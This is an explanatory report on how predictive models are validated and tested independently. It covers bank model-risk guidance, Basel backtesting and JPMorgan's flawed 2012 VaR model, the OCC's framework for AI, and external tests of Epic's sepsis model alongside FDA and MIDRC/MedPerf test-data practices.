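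Under the EU's AI Act, "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must automatically record events while they operate, and the companies that supply or use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for most stand-alone systems, and to August 2, 2028 for AI that forms part of products with their own EU safety rules. The logs should help investigators find out why a system rejected a particular applicant, but they won't show how many versions the developer tested before choosing one, because the duty covers only a system's operation.

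None of these laws requires the seller of the insurance model to have its 92% figure audited. Consumer-protection law may punish a false figure, but only after customers have seen it. In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The commission said independent testing had found the detector 53% accurate on general-purpose text.

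## What do bank regulators expect of model validation?

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, what a bond is worth and how much they could lose in a day's trading. With a regulator's permission, a large bank may also use its own models to calculate how much capital it must hold, meaning money from shareholders that can absorb losses. Capital is expensive, so a bank gains from a model that understates its risk.

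Regulators expect banks to validate their models. The bank's own employees do most of this work, so it usually isn't a third-party audit. But government examiners can read the results and question the people who produced them.

### The 2011 guidance and "effective challenge"

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model validation, SR 11-7, which remained the main US text on the subject for fifteen years. The agencies described three parts of validation. In a conceptual review, validators examine the model's design, assumptions and data. In ongoing monitoring, they check that it still works as markets, products and customers change. In outcomes analysis, they compare its predictions with what happened.

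Outcomes analysis is difficult even with thousands of loans. Suppose a model predicts that 2% of 10,000 borrowers will default within a year, and 260 default instead of 200. If each loan failed independently, the standard deviation would be 14, and 60 extra defaults would be strong evidence against the model. But loans tend to default together in a recession. If the true default rate typically moves by half a percentage point from year to year, the standard deviation is about 52, and 260 defaults are unremarkable. Because all the loans were exposed to the same year's economy, they provide much less evidence than 10,000 independent loans would. The bank also never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so it can't tell how often the model was wrong about them.

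Validators also have to be willing to deliver bad news. SR 11-7 called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the agencies thought this depended on incentives, competence and influence. For example, validators have the wrong incentives if their bonuses depend on the model's launch, and no influence if traders can ignore them. The guidance therefore covered reporting lines, pay and explicit authority to challenge developers. It also described checks such as verifying the code, studying cases in which staff had overruled the model, and running an old and a revised model side by side against real outcomes.

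### The Basel back-test

Models of trading losses get a stricter test than loan models, because they make a new forecast every day. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that sets international banking standards, introduced the test in 1996. Each day the bank calculates its value at risk (VaR), here the loss it should exceed on only one trading day in 100. If the next day's loss is larger, the bank records an exception. Supervisors count the exceptions over 250 trading days, about a year.

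Banks call this a backtest, but it scores live forecasts, because the bank fixes each figure before the outcome. It therefore avoids the overfitting that makes backtests of trading strategies unreliable. A day with no VaR figure or no profit figure counts as an exception, so the bank can't skip difficult days. The bank also has to compare VaR with both its actual profit or loss and what yesterday's portfolio would have earned with no further trades. The comparison that produces more exceptions counts.

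An accurate model should have 250 × 0.01 = 2.5 exceptions a year. If the days are independent, the probability of exactly k exceptions is

C(250, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ,

where p is the chance of an exception on any one day and C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days from 250. The table applies this formula to an accurate model and to one whose "99%" figure really covers only 98% of days. It also gives the penalties in the current Basel standard, which multiplies the bank's modelled risk by at least 1.5 to set its capital.

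| Exceptions | Zone | Add-on | Multiplier | Chance if true coverage is 99% | Chance if true coverage is 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 0 | 1.50 | 89.2% | 43.9% |
| 5 | Yellow | 0.20 | 1.70 | 6.7% | 17.7% |
| 6 | Yellow | 0.26 | 1.76 | 2.7% | 14.8% |
| 7 | Yellow | 0.33 | 1.83 | 1.0% | 10.5% |
| 8 | Yellow | 0.38 | 1.88 | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| 9 | Yellow | 0.42 | 1.92 | 0.1% | 3.6% |
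| 10 or more | Red | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.02% | 3.0% |

Countries that haven't yet adopted the current standard generally use the 1996 scale, which has a base multiplier of 3 and add-ons from 0.40 to 1.00.

An accurate model has five or more exceptions by chance about 11% of the time, while a model that exceeds its limit twice as often as it should still lands in the green zone about 44% of the time. A longer test would reduce both error rates. Over 1,000 days, a threshold of 15 exceptions would wrongly flag about 8% of accurate models and miss about 10% of those that exceed their limit twice as often as they should. But that takes four years, and by then the bank will probably have changed the model.

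The penalties roughly cancel the benefit of a small understatement. If daily profits follow a normal distribution, a model that reports a 98% figure as its 99% figure is about 12% too low. Averaged over the possible results, the multiplier is 1.66 for this model and 1.53 for an accurate one. If the bank's capital measure is also 12% too low, the bank ends up with only about 4% less capital than it should have.

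A bank that greatly understates its risk can still hold less capital despite the penalties. If it halved its risk figures, it would almost certainly be in the red zone, but the multiplier stops at 2.00, so it would hold about a third less capital than a bank with accurate figures. To deter this, supervisors can withdraw permission to use the model. Under the current standard, a trading desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year has to switch to a formula set by regulators, which usually requires more capital.

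The test also does not penalise a figure that is too high. Pérignon, Deng and Wang reported in 2008 that the six largest Canadian banks had only two exceptions in 7,354 trading days, when accurate 99% figures would have produced about 74. Such caution is safe for depositors, but it means a year without exceptions is poor evidence that a bank's model is accurate.

Exceptions also cluster in a crisis, when many banks may fail the test at the same time. After markets fell in early 2020, the EU let supervisors disregard exceptions from 2020 and 2021 that were not caused by a flaw in the model. This stopped capital requirements from jumping during the pandemic, but it also changed the scoring rule after some of the results were known.

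### JPMorgan's risk model in 2012

In January 2012, nine months after SR 11-7 was issued, JPMorgan Chase approved a VaR model that violated several of the guidance's principles. The bank's Chief Investment Office in London held a huge portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts that pay out when companies get into financial trouble, and was over its VaR limit. At the end of the month the bank switched to the new model, which cut the office's VaR from about $132 million to $66 million and brought it back under the limit. The traders kept adding to their positions, and the portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion that year.

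JPMorgan's internal investigation, published in January 2013, described how the model had passed validation. The analyst who built it worked in the same office and had never developed a VaR model before. The model ran on spreadsheets that staff updated by copying and pasting. A separate Model Review Group approved it after limited back-testing and under pressure from the business to hurry. The group did not compare the new model's results with the old one's because it assumed that the new model, being more sophisticated, should be more accurate.

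One of the spreadsheets measured how much a price had moved by dividing the change by the sum of the old and new values instead of their average. If a value rises from 100 to 110, the correct answer is 10/105, or 9.5%, but the spreadsheet gave 10/210, or 4.8%. The mistake halved the measured movements, which probably lowered the VaR. A reviewer who recalculated a few rows by hand would have found it. Anyone who ran the two models side by side would at least have had to explain why the measured risk had halved while the positions were growing.

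A daily back-test of the office's VaR might also have revealed the problem. If a 99% VaR figure is half what it should be and profits are normally distributed, losses exceed it on about 12% of days, and the fifth exception comes after about two months on average. The new model was in use for a little over three months. But a back-test relies on recorded profits, and traders in the office had been valuing their own positions too favourably. JPMorgan later cut its first-quarter profit by $459 million to correct this.

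When JPMorgan returned to the old model in May 2012, it restated the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. JPMorgan had a separate review team, but the reviewers gave way to pressure from the people who wanted the new model. The case suggests that separating reviewers from a model's supporters matters but isn't enough on its own.

### What changed in April 2026

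On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 guidance, which the FDIC had adopted in 2017, with a much shorter text that the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2. The agencies also withdrew a 2021 statement on models that detect money laundering. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded the OCC's examination booklet and its 1997 guidance on credit scoring.

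The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps much of the substance of the earlier guidance. Validation still covers conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and monitoring, and normally comes before a model's first use. If a bank urgently needs a model before it has been validated, the agencies suggest limiting its use or monitoring it more closely.

The agencies list "out-of-sample and out-of-time testing" among the ways to test a model during development. Suppose a bank has 100,000 loans from 2016 to 2019. If it trains a model on 80,000 of them, testing the model on the other 20,000 is an out-of-sample test. But the held-out borrowers lived through the same economy as the rest, so the model may do well on them and badly after interest rates rise. Testing it on loans from 2022 is an out-of-time test and can reveal that problem. Both use past data that the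 developers may already have seen, and the agencies accept that developers may run the tests themselves. Back-testing is one of several options for outcomes analysis, and the agencies have dropped their detailed discussion of VaR back-tests.

The agencies describe a model inventory as common practice. It covers models "under development or in use", with enough detail for the bank to understand the risks of each model and of all of them together. The combined risk matters because ten models that rely on the same house-price forecast can fail at the same time. The inventory isn't a log of every attempt, so a bank could try 27 versions of a credit model, enter only the best one and still have a complete inventory.

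When a bank buys a model, the seller may refuse to share the code or the data. The agencies still consider validation important and say either the bank or an outside party can do it. They say the bank should learn what it can about the design and the development data, then keep comparing the model's predictions with outcomes. A bank offered a model with "92% accuracy on unseen cases" would therefore want to measure accuracy on its own customers, which it can do without seeing the code.

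The larger changes concern how much pressure the agencies put on banks to do all this.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks for which it is most relevant | Assets of $1 billion or more | Assets above $30 billion |
| What counts as a model | Includes methods based on mathematical theories | Complex methods based on statistical, economic or financial theories. Simple spreadsheets and fixed rules don't count |
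| Independence of validators | Detailed treatment of reporting lines and pay | Enough independence to stay objective. Rigour matters more than organisational structure |
| If a bank doesn't follow it | Examiners could criticise the bank | No supervisory criticism for that alone |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

Banks treated the 2011 guidance almost as if it were law, although it never was. Orrick reports industry complaints that examiners applied it more rigidly than the agencies had intended, especially at small banks. An OCC news release (2026) presents the new guidance as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden. Regulators can still act if poor control of models leads a bank to break the law or operate unsafely. The new guidance ranks models by "materiality", which depends on how much business relies on a model and what the bank uses it for, so regulators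 can also concentrate on the models that matter most.

The agencies' view that rigour matters more than structure is reasonable, since JPMorgan's Model Review Group was correctly placed in the organisation and still did a poor review. But rigour is harder to check. An examiner can see from an organisation chart whether validators report to the head of trading, but must read the validation itself to judge its rigour, which takes time and skill. Under the new guidance, examiners also have less authority to object to a weak validation.

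The OCC and the FDIC have also set new standards that focus examiners on material financial risks instead of process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. Until a model loses money, most evidence of a bad validation concerns process and documentation. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to drop such policies, warning that they could obstruct oversight of growing AI-related risks. In March, before the new guidance came out, *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry* (Xiao, 2026) reported that risk managers had a related worry. They warned that the US was replacing supervisors with internal auditors, who work for the bank, and that this could compromise independence.

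### Generative AI and the OCC's examiner framework

The April guidance covers conventional machine learning, such as a model that estimates the chance of default. The agencies left out generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". They told banks to rely on their general risk management for these systems and planned to ask the industry how it uses AI.

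The American Banker opinion piece *regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticised the agencies for excluding these systems without saying what should replace the old expectations. It predicted that examiners would still ask banks how they test and challenge generative AI. It also noted that Enron had a risk committee and WorldCom had internal audit, but neither control was designed to challenge management.

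On 4 November 2026, the OCC gave its examiners a list of considerations in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is the US government's new term for what federal law calls artificial intelligence, and the OCC cites an executive order from the autumn of 2026 for it. The term also includes the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". Models that are neither generative nor agentic stay under the April guidance.

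The framework has sixteen components, and its main principle is that controls could become stronger as the consequences of a failure grow. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. This corrects an oddity in the April guidance, which doesn't count a system of fixed rules as a model, regardless of how much money it can move.

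Four of the components provide what the OCC calls assurance, meaning evidence that the controls still work: testing, documentation and auditability, the risks of outside suppliers, and internal audit with independent challenge. The range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing may depend on how important the use is, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Banks may also adapt ordinary validation principles to systems that give varying answers or that a supplier keeps updating. This is sensible, since a validation is of limited use once the supplier has changed the model. The framework also gives banks wide discretion over how independent the challenge needs to be.

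Documenting an agent before switching it on may be the most useful step a bank can take to make it auditable. Morrison Foerster explains that the bank may document what the agent is for, who can use it, which data and systems it can reach, what actions it can take and when a person has to step in. The bank may update this record after any material change. If the record limits the agent to refunding card payments of up to $200, an auditor can search its logs for larger refunds. Without a written limit, the auditor would find the same refunds but couldn't tell whether they were mistakes.

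The OCC also wants examiners to consider both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Ordinary test sets often miss these events. If an agent makes a disastrous payment once in 10,000 transactions, a test of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none. A bank would need about 30,000 test transactions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Limiting what such an agent can do and having a person approve large payments may protect the bank better than a high test score.

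The framework creates no new requirements for banks, and the OCC expects to revise it regularly. It is for the OCC's own examiners, while the Federal Reserve and the FDIC supervise many other banks. The OCC prepared the text with the help of AI, and a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

### The UK and the euro area

British and European supervisors have kept more of the structure that US agencies now play down. Supervisory statement SS1/23 from the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which took effect in May 2024, sets out five principles for banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate capital. One principle is independent validation, which should provide continuing and effective challenge to how models are developed and used. A named senior manager is accountable for the bank's overall management of model risk, so the regulator knows whom to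 question when validation fails. The statement sets expectations rather than binding rules, but the PRA asked banks to assess themselves against it and plan how to fix any shortcomings.

The PRA defines a model broadly enough to include machine learning and has no separate principle for AI. It suggests that banks consider how easily people can explain a model, and whether its data may be biased, when they judge its complexity. Unlike the American guidance, the PRA's principles don't exclude generative AI, so a British bank has to decide how to validate a language model under principles written mostly with simpler models in mind.

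The European Central Bank (ECB) has a narrower guide that covers models used to calculate capital, but it gives more detail on independence. Validators can work in a separate unit from the developers, under either a different senior manager or the same one. At smaller and simpler banks, they may be separate staff within the same unit. The weaker the separation, the more the ECB wants other safeguards, such as regular checks by internal audit. In July 2025 the ECB added a section on machine learning. It expects banks to be able to explain such models and to show that better performance justifies the extra complexity. A bank that wants to replace a simple formula with a neural network therefore needs to compare the two first, a step that JPMorgan's reviewers did not take with their new model.

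The ECB's guide isn't binding by itself, but it explains how the ECB applies EU law. A bank needs the ECB's approval to use an internal model to calculate its required capital. The ECB also sends its own teams to inspect models. Between 2016 and 2021 it carried out 200 of these investigations at 65 banks and found more than 5,000 shortcomings, although the banks had already validated the models themselves. The corrections raised the banks' risk-weighted assets, the total from which regulators calculate required capital, by about €275 billion, or 12%.

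## How are medical prediction models tested independently?

A hospital that buys a prediction model needs to know how well the model will work on its own patients.

In internal validation, developers test the model on patients left out of the training data but drawn from the same hospitals. In external validation, researchers run the finished model on records from a hospital that supplied no training data. In prospective validation, the model scores patients as they arrive, before anyone knows which of them will fall ill. A developer can run all of these tests itself, so an "external" test isn't necessarily independent.

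| Test | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | The model only memorised its training patients | It may rely on equipment or habits peculiar to those hospitals |
| External, on old records | The model works only where it was built | The records may include information that staff entered too late to be useful |
| Prospective | Information from after the prediction raised the score | Whether patients do any better |

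### What AUC measures

Most of these tests report the AUC, short for "area under the curve". The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops the disease than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. For example, a model might give scores of 9 and 4 to two patients who develop the disease, and scores of 5, 2 and 1 to three who don't. It would rank five of the six possible pairs correctly, so its AUC would be 0.83.

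Zech and colleagues showed in 2018 that an internal AUC can overstate how well a model performs at other hospitals. They trained a model to detect pneumonia using chest X-rays from two hospital systems, one with pneumonia in 34% of its images and the other in about 1%. The AUC was 0.931 on held-out X-rays from those systems and 0.815 on X-rays from a third. A model trained on such a mixture can score well partly by identifying which hospital took the X-ray.

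The AUC covers every possible alarm threshold, so it doesn't show how many alerts a hospital will get at the threshold it chooses. Working this out requires two figures for that threshold: sensitivity, the share of sick patients the model flags, and positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who are sick.

### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, the largest supplier of electronic health records to US hospitals, released a model that recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model, which it had built on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

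In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published what they described as the first independent validation of the model. They tested it on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients in 2018 and 2019 and found an AUC of 0.63. The counts below are for the hospital's alert threshold.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases while raising alerts on 18% of all stays, and about one alert in eight was right. Doctors had already started treating many of the flagged patients. Only 183 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (7%) were flagged by the model and had not received antibiotics in time.

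Epic's figure and the Michigan team's can both be correct, because they measure different things. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one that US health agencies use, and excluded scores from after a clinician had acted. Their test is closer to what a hospital buys the model to do, which is to find sepsis that its doctors haven't noticed yet.

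According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, Epic replied that the analysis had skipped the tuning required before real use and had set the threshold too low for ordinary wards. Epic also denied that the model was secret, saying that customers could see the full formula. The objection to the threshold is fair with regard to false alarms, which a higher threshold would have reduced. But a higher threshold would also have missed more than 67% of cases, and it can't explain the lower AUC, which doesn't depend on the choice of threshold.

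A later study at the same hospital found a likely reason for the gap. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes an analysis of scores the model had given to 77,000 patients. The AUC was 0.87 with scores from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 with only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 with only scores from before anyone ordered a blood culture. A doctor who orders a blood culture already suspects an infection. The researchers think the model was using signs of that suspicion in the records, which resembles temporal leakage in a backtest.

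### The second version

Epic released a new sepsis model in 2022 that hospitals can tune to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the scores it produced in daily use across 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
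| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC before clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

This time the independent results agreed with Epic's own AUC figures of 0.83 to 0.86, and the AUC hardly fell when the team removed the effect of clinicians' suspicions. The old model ran silently alongside the new one and did worse at every site, scoring 0.65 to 0.84. More than 100 organisations were still using the old model in August 2025.

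The new model is unreliable in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the team followed Epic's advice and excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour. The model caught 60% of the remaining cases at Michigan, which is about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

The scoring method also makes a large difference. Researchers usually take each patient's highest score, which favours the model, because patients without sepsis often go home within hours and give it few chances to raise a false alarm. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, compared this method with one that evaluates each hour's prediction separately. On the same 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area, the new model's AUC was 0.86 by the usual method and 0.62 by the hourly one, with 24 false alerts for every true one.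 When they simulated the common practice of muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after each alarm, the AUC fell to 0.53.

Wong and colleagues also judged individual predictions over the following 12 hours and got 0.75 to 0.85. The two teams did the calculation differently, and Tuttle and colleagues tested the model without local tuning, so the results don't contradict each other. But a hospital can't tell from an AUC of 0.86 alone how many alarms its nurses will have to answer.

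A 2026 review pooled 22 outside studies of several Epic models, covering 2.3 million patients. The sepsis model's average AUC was 0.65, below the range Epic had reported, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. Epic replied that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models and pointed to the 2026 results from the four health systems. That reply is reasonable, but those results came out about four years after the new model did.

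None of these studies shows whether the alerts save lives. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* contrasts Epic's first model with TREWS, a sepsis alert from Johns Hopkins that was associated with fewer deaths in a prospective study at several hospitals. That study compared patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed within three hours with patients whose alerts they confirmed later or not at all. The hospitals didn't assign patients to these groups at random, so some of the difference in deaths may come from which patients got a quick response.

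### What the FDA asks for

Epic released its first model to hospitals without clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews software that it regulates as a medical device. Three FDA documents give nonbinding recommendations on test data for AI under review. A company may use another approach if it satisfies the law.

FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is the broadest guidance, but it is still a draft. The agency asks companies to describe how they keep test data "sequestered from the development process", and says the data should generally come from different sites from those used to build the model. It suggests that at least three geographically varied US sites may be appropriate. If clinicians supply the correct answers, the company should report how many clinicians there were, what information they could see and how often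 they disagreed. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing this guidance is among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027.

Repeated scores gradually reveal a hidden test. FDA's *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* (2022) addresses this problem with practical advice on reusing test data. The guidance is final but covers only software that points out possible abnormalities on medical images. A company that wants to reuse test cases should draw them at random from a larger, growing collection and set a small limit on how often it uses each case. Only a separate assessment team should have access to the data, and developers should see only summary results. The company should also log who opened the data, when, and what the results were.

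FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), also final, lets a company get advance approval for changes to its model, many of which would otherwise need a new FDA review. The company submits a plan that describes each intended change, how it will develop and test the change, and what harm the change could do. For example, the maker of a lung-scan model might plan to retrain it yearly and release a new version only if it finds at least as many tumours in sequestered scans, without more false alarms. Setting the criteria in advance, as in preregistration, stops the company from choosing the pass mark after seeing the result. A change outside the plan can still require a new submission, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) point out in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

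The FDA has less guidance on medical devices that use generative AI. In an August discussion paper, FDA (2026) asked for views on how to test these devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. The agency plans to draft guidance in the coming year.

### Keeping the test data out of developers' hands

A company can follow all this guidance and still hold its own test data, and the FDA relies largely on the company's account of who saw it. In two projects, an outside party holds the data instead.

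The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC), a US collection that began with scans of COVID-19 patients, keeps part of its data closed for unbiased testing and regulatory approval. About 80% of patients go into a public collection for training models and 20% into the closed, or sequestered, collection, according to *Longitudinal assessment of demographic representativeness*. MIDRC assigns whole patients, so one person's scans can't end up in both collections.

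*Sequestration of imaging studies in MIDRC* describes the software that makes the split. The software sorts patients into groups that share characteristics such as age, sex, race and COVID-19 status, then divides each group separately. A random split could leave too few patients from a small group in the test set. If 50 of 5,000 patients belong to such a group, a random fifth would contain 10 on average but could easily contain 5 or 15. In trials on 5,000 patients, the method gave better-balanced halves than random assignment, except for very rare groups.

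MIDRC used hidden test cases in a public contest, the *MIDRC mRALE Mastermind Grand Challenge*, in which teams built models to grade the severity of COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Teams trained their models on 2,079 public cases and submitted the software, which the organisers ran on 814 cases that the teams couldn't see. The best of the nine models reached an agreement of 0.885 with radiologists' grades, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The organisers took the test cases from scans awaiting release and did not use the regulators' reserve.

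The scans in the closed collection come from the same hospitals as the public ones, so testing on them is closer to internal than external validation for a developer who trained on the public scans.

MedPerf, a free platform from the MLCommons consortium, sends the model to the hospital and leaves the data there. *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2023) describes the process.

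1. A committee of clinicians and researchers defines the task and supplies one program to prepare the data and another to calculate the scores.
2. Each hospital runs the preparation program on its own patients' data and registers the dataset, without uploading it.
3. Developers submit their models as self-contained software packages.
4. The hospital runs the models on its own computers and, if it approves, sends back only the scores.

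The largest trial was a 2022 contest in outlining brain tumours on scans, in which 32 institutions on six continents tested 41 models. Zenk and colleagues reported in 2025 that the models generally did well on average, but that the worst results revealed failures on particular kinds of data. Pooling all the scans in one test might have hidden these failures. Smaller pilots covered pancreas scans, chest X-rays and recognising the stages of an operation.

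MedPerf protects patients' data better than it protects the developer's model, because each hospital receives a working copy of the model. A secure enclave could hide the model from the hospital. Outsiders also have to trust each hospital's labels and reported scores, because nobody else can look at the scans.

### How many cleared devices have been tested this way?

Most FDA-authorised AI medical devices have no public record of a prospective test. Wu and colleagues examined 130 devices authorised between 2015 and 2020. For 126 of them, the public summaries described only retrospective studies, and 93 of the 130 had no publicly reported test at more than one site.

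More recent counts are only somewhat better. Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues (2024) looked for published clinical tests of 521 devices and found none for 226 (43%). They classed 148 (28%) as prospectively tested, including 22 with randomised trials. Windecker and colleagues (2025) reviewed the FDA's summaries for 903 devices and found a clinical performance study for 505. Only 41 of those studies were described as prospective and 12 as randomised.

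The last two reviews differ partly because a journal article may appear after clearance or contain details that the FDA's summary omits. Companies may also have given the FDA tests that they never published, so the counts show how little outsiders can check and may understate how much testing took place. Not every device needs a prospective trial, because software that sharpens an image poses less risk than software that determines which patient a doctor sees first.

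### Does one independent test settle anything?

Van Calster and colleagues argued in 2023 that there is "no such thing as a validated prediction model", because performance depends on the place and the time. Outside tests of the first version of Epic's sepsis model, for example, produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that one locally trained model's accuracy and advance warning also varied substantially with the definition of sepsis.

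The share of a model's alerts that are correct can vary between hospitals even if the model works equally well in all of them. Suppose it flags 60% of patients with sepsis and 10% of the rest. Then 31% of its alerts are correct in a hospital where 7% of patients get sepsis, compared with 11% in a hospital where 2% do.

A model's behavior can also change over time. When COVID-19 reached the US, daily alerts from Epic's first model rose by 43% across 24 hospitals even though those hospitals had 35% fewer patients, so the number of alerts per patient more than doubled. Some of those patients were severely ill, so the extra alerts weren't necessarily wrong, but a threshold chosen in 2019 now produced a very different workload.

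A hospital can't infer from a good result elsewhere how well a model will work for its own patients. A bad result is more informative because it can undermine a general claim. Epic had presented 0.76 to 0.83 as typical, and a result of 0.63 at one hospital was enough to show that buyers couldn't rely on those figures. Tests at several varied sites also give a range, which is more useful to a buyer than an average.

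Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital test the model locally, and the thresholds in their table show why. MetroHealth's threshold of 35 would catch well under 60% of cases at Michigan, where catching 60% requires a threshold of 14. But local testing is hard for small hospitals. If 3.3% of patients get sepsis, as in Boston, a hospital needs about 3,000 admissions to see 100 cases, and the margin of error on an AUC of 0.85 is then about ±0.05. A sample of that size is enough to detect a drop to 0.63 but not a drop to 0.82. Nong and colleagues (2025) found that 61% of US hospitals using predictive models had checked their accuracy on local data.

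Monitoring gets harder once staff act on the alerts. If a nurse responds to an alert and prompt treatment prevents sepsis, the correct warning looks like a false alarm. If the alert leads a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, the patient may count as a sepsis case partly because of the alert, which makes the model look better than it is. A hospital can avoid both problems by first running the model for a few months with its scores recorded but hidden from staff, as the Boston hospitals did. The four health systems couldn't do this with the new model because they already depended on sepsis alerts for patient care.
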